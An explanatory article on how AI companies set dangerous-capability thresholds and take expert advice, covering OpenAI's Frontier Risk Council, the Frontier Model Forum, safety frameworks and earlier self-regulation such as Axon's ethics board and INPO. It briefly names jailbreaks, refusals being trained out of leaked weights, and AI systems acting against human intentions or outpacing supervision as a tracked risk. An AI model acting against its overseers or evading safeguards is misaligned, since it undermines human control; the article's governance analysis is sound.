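# Frontier risk councils and the Frontier Model Forum: how AI companies set capability limits and share threat models

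## What expert councils and industry forums do in AI safety

AI companies take advice on the dangerous capabilities of their models from two kinds of body. An advisory council is a group of outside experts whom a single company appoints. OpenAI announced one in December 2025, the Frontier Risk Council, made up of cyber defenders and security practitioners. An industry forum is an organisation that competing companies fund together to agree on good practice and share information. The main one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Neither kind of body can give a company orders. In September 2026, news reports described plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a body that could, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

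The advice concerns a few very large harms. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), its members' safety policies each cover at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against human intentions or improve themselves faster than people can supervise.

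### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. One example was Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release in August 2026.

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, what stops them now, and what an AI model would change. For example, someone with a little scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon can easily read about the subject, but laboratory work takes practice, and specialists may conclude that most such people would fail at that step. They call the step a bottleneck. A model that could coach the person through the laboratory work would remove the bottleneck, whereas one that only repeated the textbook would change little.

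Uplift is how much a model raises an actor's chance of causing harm, compared with using only the tools the actor already has. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a direct way to measure it. Researchers ask novices to simulate the core steps of an attack, give only some of the novices the model, and compare the results. In a hypothetical example, if 5 in 100 novices succeeded without the model and 20 in 100 succeeded with it, the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

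A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a company has said in advance that it will add safeguards, restrict release or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided.

Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. The most familiar is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. But users can often talk a model out of refusing (a "jailbreak"), and anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can train the refusals away. So companies also monitor use, restrict who gets access, and guard the weights against theft.

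A frontier AI framework, or safety framework, is a company's published policy that links thresholds to tests and safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both first appeared in late 2023. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by independent experts.

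### If X, then Y before Z

Most frameworks are based on a conditional rule. If a test shows that a model has a certain capability, the company must have a certain safeguard in place before it takes the next step, which is usually releasing the model and, at higher levels of danger, developing it further.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, gave a full example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The commitment applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky pictured someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggested that a chance above 10 percent might count as substantial. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined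 person from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same rule. The sceptics expect to pay for little more than the tests. Karnofsky also expected companies to use such rules for planning, since a company that foresees a capability in two years knows which safeguards it must have built by then.

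The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which a company first judges whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if so, whether safeguards reduce the risk enough to proceed. Crossing a threshold therefore does not automatically stop development or release. OpenAI's framework applies this at two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level, where it could open a new route to severe harm, also needs them during development, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

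Most tests are easier than the real task. A model that fails a biology quiz probably cannot help someone make a weapon, but passing does not show that it can. Companies therefore leave a margin and act when they can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, based on internal tests from the preceding days and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI set the threshold, judged the evidence and decided the response itself, tightening its security controls and pausing the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

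METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve AI safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. Cohere's had none. These counts date from December 2025, and companies often revise their frameworks.

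### Who fills in the blanks

How much such a rule restrains a company depends on who writes X, who judges whether a model has reached it, and who can stop Z.

Companies write their own safety frameworks, but they draw on each other's work. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and lists the Frontier Model Forum among its sources of feedback. The forum has also tried to supply common wording. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out what it calls an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold for biology. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but in the text that METR reproduces, the law leaves the framework's content, including the thresholds, to the developer.

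OpenAI's documents show why the drafting matters. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, less than a hundredth of the earlier dollar figure. Although lawmakers changed the definition of the harm, the new document's top tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Critical thresholds of 2025 almost word for word.

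Most of the work of judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold falls to the company's own staff. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. It may ask for independent expert opinion, and the company brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and they are available, but neither the experts nor the testers make the final decision. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has or has not crossed a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the evidence. This is reasonable given how rough the tests are, but it makes the finding hard for anyone else to check.

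Senior leaders or the board have the power to stop Z. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a committee of its board oversees those decisions. Other policies that METR excerpts leave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates at Microsoft, senior leadership at Amazon, the chief scientist at Cohere, and the board or its risk committee at the South Korean company Naver. None of the accountability passages METR quotes gives an outsider a veto over a release.

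### Three kinds of body compared

Councils and forums advise in this process. They can help to write X, and a council may help to interpret a test, but they cannot stop Z. A self-regulatory organisation could stop Z, because it sets rules for its members and can enforce them. The industry funds it, and it usually works under a government regulator. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine stockbrokers or bar them from the trade, and which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

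| | Advisory council | Industry forum | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | One company | The member companies | Members, often with public representatives, under rules that a regulator approves |
| Who pays | The company | The member companies | Members, mainly through fees |
| What it sees | What the company chooses to show it | What members choose to share | Records that it can demand from members |
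| What it can compel | Nothing | Nothing | Compliance, through fines, suspension or expulsion |
| To whom it answers | The company | Its members | Usually a government regulator, as well as its members |

The table is a simplification. A council has some leverage if its members are willing to resign in public, and so does a forum if its members would be embarrassed to ignore guidance they helped write. But this leverage depends on the people involved and on how much the company minds bad publicity.

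### Why companies want them

The most obvious reason AI companies consult outside experts is that engineers who build language models seldom know which step of a weapons programme defeats amateurs, or what a hospital's network looks like to an intruder. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats consultation with specialists as a normal part of threat modelling. Karnofsky suggested an experiment that shows how specific the missing knowledge is. A human expert would play the part of a future AI model and advise novices by text message while they attempt harmless laboratory tasks, and researchers would record where the advice makes a difference. Test designers could learn from the transcripts what to look for. Another difficulty in cybersecurity is that defenders and attackers use the same techniques, so somebody has to say where useful help ends and misuse begins, a task OpenAI gave its Frontier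 Risk Council.

Expert advice to one company does not address risks that any competitor's model could also create. If five companies sell models that can help an intruder, one company's refusals mostly send the intruder to a competitor. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the post that announced the council, OpenAI explained that it was working on shared threat models through the FMF because it expected that misuse might be possible with any frontier model in the industry. Google makes a similar point in its framework about some of its measures, whose "social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied".

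Companies also fear that a careful developer will lose ground to a careless one, and by mid-2025 several had addressed this in their frameworks. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first announce the change and confirm that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at the time had a comparable clause, with a promise to press for regulation. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

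Such clauses are understandable, but they let the least careful serious competitor weaken everyone's limits. A related problem arises when a company compares each new model only with what is already on the market. Suppose a company would act if a new model raised a novice's chance of success by ten percentage points. Five releases in a row, each adding four points to what the last one made possible, would raise that chance by twenty points without ever triggering the rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". As one possible remedy, it suggests that developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to know what that norm is. This would help against backsliding, but it would not raise the norm or bind a company that declined to take part.

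### The standing worry

A company that appoints a council chooses and pays its members, and decides which questions they hear and what evidence they see. When OpenAI announced the Frontier Risk Council, it did not promise to publish the council's advice or to explain any decision to reject it. A forum has a similar problem on a larger scale, since its income comes from the firms whose practices it describes, and its language tends to be mild. On publishing risk assessments, for example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* advises that "firms should also consider committing" to share information "as appropriate", which a company could ignore without contradicting the advice.

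Karnofsky, a supporter of the approach, conceded much of this in the Carnegie Endowment primer. He did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he thought regulation should end up stricter than anything the companies would choose. He defended the voluntary stage by arguing that nobody yet knew how to write good thresholds or tests, and that companies could learn fastest by trying. In 2024 he imagined formal standards and outside audits starting within one to two years, with regulation possible soon after.

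Some of the regulation has since arrived. *Second key update* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the international report's findings, warns that companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed".

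## What earlier expert boards and industry self-regulation achieved, 1979 to 2022

Companies had tried both expert boards and industry self-regulation before frontier models existed. Google and Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, each appointed outsiders to advise them on AI. American nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers set up industry programmes to oversee their own safety. The results ranged from Google's council, which collapsed before its first meeting, to the nuclear utilities' inspectorate, which another industry later tried to copy.

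### Google's council of 2019

Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. The previous year, employees had protested against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone imagery for the US Air Force, and the company had responded with AI principles. The council would advise on hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. He planned four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), Walker said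 that the council's reports would "help keep us honest" but that the council could not veto a project.

People objected to the membership at once. Some AI experts questioned the choice of a drone company's chief executive so soon after Maven. On 1 April, Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal over what they described as her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views (Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council. Google dissolved it on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

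The council never met, so it gave Google no advice. Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, explained that the members had expected to spend a full day testing Google's draft policy on facial recognition, at least a quarter of the time the company wanted from them. She thought they would have done it well, though nobody can check this, and that Google still had an untested policy. She also faulted Google for not explaining why it had chosen these people, which left the company with little to say when its staff objected.

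Acquisti's resignation changed little compared with the petition. The petitioners wanted one member removed, but Google abolished the whole council. Employees had already done more to shape Google's AI policy through the Maven protest than the council ever did. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that a future board publish specific recommendations and that Google state whether it had followed them and why.

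### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon's board lasted four years and left a much fuller record. The company created it in 2018 to advise on AI-powered policing products, but the board could not approve or block them. The Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) sets out the terms. Axon chose the first members and paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Members agreed to keep products in development confidential, and in return Axon's engineers answered their questions in detail. Members could speak freely about a product once it became public. Axon also accepted written operating principles, including a promise to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, drafted the agendas and helped write the report.

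Many civil rights advocates whom Axon invited declined to join, some because of the confidentiality agreement. Axon's presentations used up much of the time at the first two meetings, and members learned of one product only shortly before they had to discuss it. They asked to be briefed earlier, while Axon could still change a design cheaply, and Axon agreed.

The board had its clearest success in June 2019. It concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, with error rates that varied by race and sex, and asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match faces to a database, which Axon did. The commitment required Axon to give up fairly little, however. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on such a product, and the cameras' batteries could not have supported continuous scanning through a shift. Axon also did not rule out face recognition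 in the future, according to Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It*. Members later credited the board with other changes, including the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media.

In May 2022, the board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of a Taser mounted on a drone. Officers would have used it only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. According to the Policing Project's summary of the board's reasoning, the members took seriously the chance that the weapon would save lives. The majority voted no because some police agencies fail to enforce their own policies or punish misconduct, so good rules for the drone might not be followed. The board also specified the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway.

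That month a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. The board had never considered this use. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired it, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as the operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

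Nine of the twelve members resigned, among them Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) explains that they had known they were only advisers, and Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time it had also broken its commitment to ask for it. Al Arabiya English's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022), which carried reporting by Reuters, indicates that a member told Reuters about the resignations on or before 5 June and that Smith then announced a pause in the project. The resignations very likely contributed to the pause, although Smith's plan had also drawn criticism from outside the board.

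The resignations paused the project but did not end it. By April 2023 Axon was again describing weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for military and police use, though it had not yet shipped any Taser drones. In September 2022 Axon had also appointed a new advisory council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents. The Markup found no public reports or published operating principles from this council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. The members who resigned had given up their access to Axon's plans, and a weaker body replaced them.

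The advice on face recognition lasted longer. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on watch lists. In an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado, Friedman objected that Axon had not published its evaluations of the technology. Smith replied that accuracy had improved greatly since 2019 and that the trial was research, not a product launch. The board had always intended to reconsider the question as the technology improved, so a new trial did not in itself contradict its advice, but the board no longer existed by December 2025 and could not review the question.

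### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A commission that President Carter appointed called on the industry to set its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. The utilities pay for it, and no law requires it to exist.

INPO's main tool is peer inspection. Teams that include experienced staff from other utilities visit each plant, watch the crews at work and compare what they see with INPO's performance criteria. INPO then rates the plant. In 2011, INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

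In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO's first years, the political scientist Joseph Rees described a closed annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how every plant had scored. The head of a badly run plant had to sit among colleagues who knew that an accident at his plant could ruin them too. INPO kept the ratings from the public because it believed plant managers would be more candid with inspectors if their words would not reach a newspaper.

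Rees took his title from this shared exposure. After Three Mile Island, utility executives believed that the public would not forgive a second serious accident at anyone's plant. They also shared a financial risk, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney treats this mutual liability as the reason the industry acted, and adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He probably overstates the role of liability. In 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, much less than a utility stood to lose if the government closed its plant. The difficulty of getting insurance outside INPO does give INPO real leverage, because an American utility cannot run a reactor uninsured.

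Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Rees discusses at length, shows the government's part most clearly. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure helped to remove the company's two most senior executives, but only after the shutdown. They left soon after INPO's president wrote to the company's board condemning its management.

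INPO's contribution to safety is harder to establish than its reputation suggests. Every American nuclear utility joined, so researchers have no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its own rules in the same years. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry lobby group NEI, credits two decades of better performance to the utilities' own safety culture, the NRC and INPO. Jeff Place of INPO gave the utilities' staff "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The case for INPO therefore depends mainly on close observation of how it works, as in Rees's book.

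It has still won support outside the nuclear industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission proposed a similar body for offshore drilling. One idea, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010), was for the new body to share its evaluations with insurers and regulators. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reported that the commission saw a parallel between the two industries because a whole industry's reputation can depend on "its lowest-performing members". The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, insisted that the new body would add to strong federal regulation, not replace it. In 2011 the oil companies created the Center for Offshore Safety inside their lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, although the commission had warned that the institute's lobbying made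 it a poor choice to run such a body.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry also began regulating itself after a disaster. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to their neighbours. They assessed their own compliance, and the association did not publicly punish those that fell short.

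Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, so King and Lenox could follow some 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 member and non-member companies up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's total with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same industry.

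Members of Responsible Care improved their environmental performance no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that, without penalties, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. The results do not prove that Responsible Care made any company pollute more, since the companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture.

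Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this, using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly 70 percent. Both estimates depend on the statistical method used to adjust for companies choosing to join. If both are right, the same codes reduced accidents but not pollution. A plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company that has it and damages the whole industry's reputation, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

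All of these data predate the association's requirement, introduced in the early 2000s, that outside auditors certify members' management systems. The findings therefore describe Responsible Care when companies assessed their own performance.

### Conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

INPO and the early Responsible Care differed in four main ways.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care, 1988 to 2001 |
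|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Peer teams visit every plant about every two years | Companies assessed themselves |
| Sanctions | Poor ratings shown to fellow chief executives; trouble with insurance | No explicit penalties |
| Shared liability | Every reactor owner contributes after a major accident | Damage to the industry's reputation |
| A state that can step in | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforced general law but not the programme's codes |

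Because the two cases differ in four ways, they cannot show which difference mattered most. Peach Bottom suggests that inspection and peer pressure can fail against a stubborn company until the state acts. The accident study suggests that a programme may do some good without inspectors or penalties where companies already fear the harm it targets. Catastrophic misuse of an AI model resembles an accident more than routine pollution, which is a modest reason to hope that even a weak forum could help.

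AI companies would find inspection harder to copy than it looks in the table. INPO's teams know from long experience what a well-run control room looks like, whereas the tests for dangerous AI capabilities are still rough. Most nuclear utilities in 1979 also had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by admitting a mistake to another utility. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so inspectors from a rival would learn things their employer could use.

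The strength of an industry body's sanctions depends on what a member loses by leaving. Expulsion puts a stockbroker out of business, and a nuclear plant cannot run without insurance. An AI company that leaves an industry forum can keep selling its models. No American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, so if a forum failed to persuade a member, no regulator could shut down the company's systems as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

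AI companies depend only partly on each other's safety. A catastrophe involving one company's model might well bring strict regulation on all of them, but a rival could also gain customers from it, which no other utility could do after Three Mile Island. A developer that expects to benefit from a competitor's disgrace has less reason to help that competitor improve.

An AI company could copy the best features of Axon's board, since it has the power to grant early briefings, a written duty to consult, independent staff and the right to publish. The threat of resignation would be harder to reproduce. Axon's advisers could explain publicly why they were resigning because Smith had already announced the drones, but advisers who quit over an unreleased model, under a similar confidentiality agreement, might not be free to give their reasons.

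## The founding of the Frontier Model Forum, 2023 to 2024

Four AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It is much weaker than the nuclear industry's INPO because it does not inspect or rate its members. The nuclear utilities created INPO after an accident, whereas the AI companies acted early, while governments were still deciding whether and how to regulate them.

### From the White House to the forum

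OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following summer the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the G7 had begun talks on AI called the Hiroshima process, and the US Senate was holding hearings. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to share information about risks and to establish or join a forum for common safety standards.

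Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later. In a joint statement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they said the forum would support safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and academics, and encourage uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Kent Walker, who had announced Google's short-lived ethics council in 2019, spoke for Google. The founders promised a public library of tests for frontier models and an Advisory Board of people from varied backgrounds. They also planned to consult governments and civil society on the forum's design within weeks.

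On 25 October 2023 the forum named its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who had led work on AI at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* also introduced a research fund and the forum's first publication, a short text on red teaming, the practice of deliberately probing a system for harmful capabilities or outputs. The members started with definitions because they wanted companies, researchers and governments to use the same terms. They were also working on a procedure for sharing information with one another about dangerous capabilities, some of which they had already found in areas relevant to national security. They did not sign an agreement to share such information until March 2025.

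### Who belongs and who does not

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, ten months after signing the White House commitments. The Frontier Model Forum required them to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in their development work. The same six companies, all American, were its members in December 2025, according to the Forum's *Annual Report*.

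The founders originally defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this excluded everything then on the market. The current definition, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best model released more than a year ago scored 60 on a set of tests and today's best model scores 90, a company with a new model that scores 65 would still qualify. The forum chose this looser definition to admit companies somewhat behind the leaders.

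The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also lists safety conditions that a company must meet. The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, even if the process has never done so. It must also support outside research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to funding the forum for at least three years.

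Several developers of advanced models do not belong to the forum, including Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu. The forum can publish guidance that these companies may choose to follow, but it has no agreement with them.

### How the forum works

The forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and other business leagues. They may lobby, and many do. On launch day, the Fortune reporter Paolo Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described the forum as perhaps the first real AI lobby, formed to help shape new rules for the technology.

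The forum responds that it does not lobby, though it does advise officials in public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists responses to government requests for comment on biological AI models and on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as well as testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. American disclosure law generally does not count such submissions as lobbying, so the forum's claim is plausible. But the forum still gives its members a shared voice in Washington, and each member can also lobby on its own.

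Meserole runs the forum under an operating board of the members' representatives. At the end of 2025 the board had six people, one from each company: Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and a director in Amazon's cloud business. Judging by their titles, most of them work on policy rather than on building or testing models.

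Members' fees fund the forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, when it averaged $500,000 per member. Programmes accounted for 55 percent of spending in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025, and administration for most of the rest. The forum cannot hire many specialists on this budget, so it relies heavily on experts who work for its members.

The forum's work falls into four streams. AI-Bio concerns models that could help someone cause a biological disaster, and AI-Cyber concerns models that could help attackers break into computer systems. AI Security is about protecting the models and the systems companies use to train and run them. Frontier AI Frameworks deals with the companies' safety policies. Nuclear risks fall within the forum's mission but did not have a separate stream in the annual report. The forum published a research update on AI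 and nuclear security in January 2026.

In the forum's biology stream, biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies meet in a bi-monthly working group to try to identify good practice on threat models, tests, thresholds and safeguards. Their meetings contributed to three issue briefs (short guidance papers) published between December 2024 and May 2025. The forum also published briefs on safety frameworks, followed by longer technical reports on how to implement the frameworks. This process lets the people who run the tests compare notes, but the resulting text is likely to contain only what six competitors are willing to publish.

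One of the biology briefs, from March 2025, offers preliminary views on which test information companies should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. There are good reasons to keep some of it private, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could also help an attacker. But each company decides for itself what to keep private.

The forum cannot audit a member's tests, punish a member that breaks its own framework, or publish a result that a member withholds. It can reject an applicant that does not meet its conditions, but once a company has joined, it has to rely on persuasion. Meserole is also poorly placed to criticise a member in public, because the members' representatives oversee his work.

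### The AI Safety Fund

The forum has more money for outside researchers than for its own work. It launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The annual report puts the fund at $12 million.

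The companies presented the fund as one way to keep the promise they had made at the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. They asked the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, to administer it. Researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups would apply through open calls for proposals. An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience would support Meridian's work.

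The first round of grants, in April 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients to develop biosafety tests, methods for assessing dangerous capabilities and ways to detect deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, although Meserole writes in the annual report that more than $10 million has been allocated.

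Two grants produced tests that companies could use to judge whether a model has reached a biological threshold. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Many laboratory failures are hard to diagnose from a textbook, so the questions include original photographs and microscope images and test whether a model can work out what went wrong. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons that follow the steps an attacker would have to take. At the end of 2025 it had not yet released them, pending a review of whether they could help an attacker.

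Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum took over the fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the forum will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. The change removed the intermediary, so researchers who test the companies' models now have to ask an organisation that those companies control for any further grants. The earlier work is no less useful, since other scientists can check the virology test for themselves, but the change is a reason to want other sources of funding.

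### The Seoul commitments

The day after Amazon and Meta joined the forum, the British and South Korean governments opened an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there on 21 May 2024. The signatories were the forum's six members and ten other companies, among them xAI, Mistral, Samsung and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

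The central promise concerns intolerable risk. In the full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, the companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They must then

- assess whether a model has reached a threshold, and how close it is;
- explain how they will keep the risk below the threshold, through measures such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights;
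- continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold;
- in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

These are risk thresholds, which may differ from capability thresholds. A model that can coach a novice through making a dangerous virus has crossed a capability threshold, but the company may conclude that the remaining risk is tolerable if it can reliably block such requests and protect the model's weights. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how they deploy the model.

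The commitments leave companies to define a severe risk and decide how likely a disaster must be before the risk becomes intolerable. A company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the commitments do not specify who should do this. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details, though they should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

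Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted thresholds that work across companies and countries. Governments did not set such thresholds at Seoul. Countries set a goal the next day of developing proposals with companies, academics and civil society before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

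The commitments gave the forum its main task. Sixteen companies had promised to write frameworks within about nine months, and few had done so before. The commitments also required them to contribute to emerging best practice and take it into account, so someone had to establish what that practice was. Meserole said in Seoul that the forum looked forward to helping "turn the commitments into practice".

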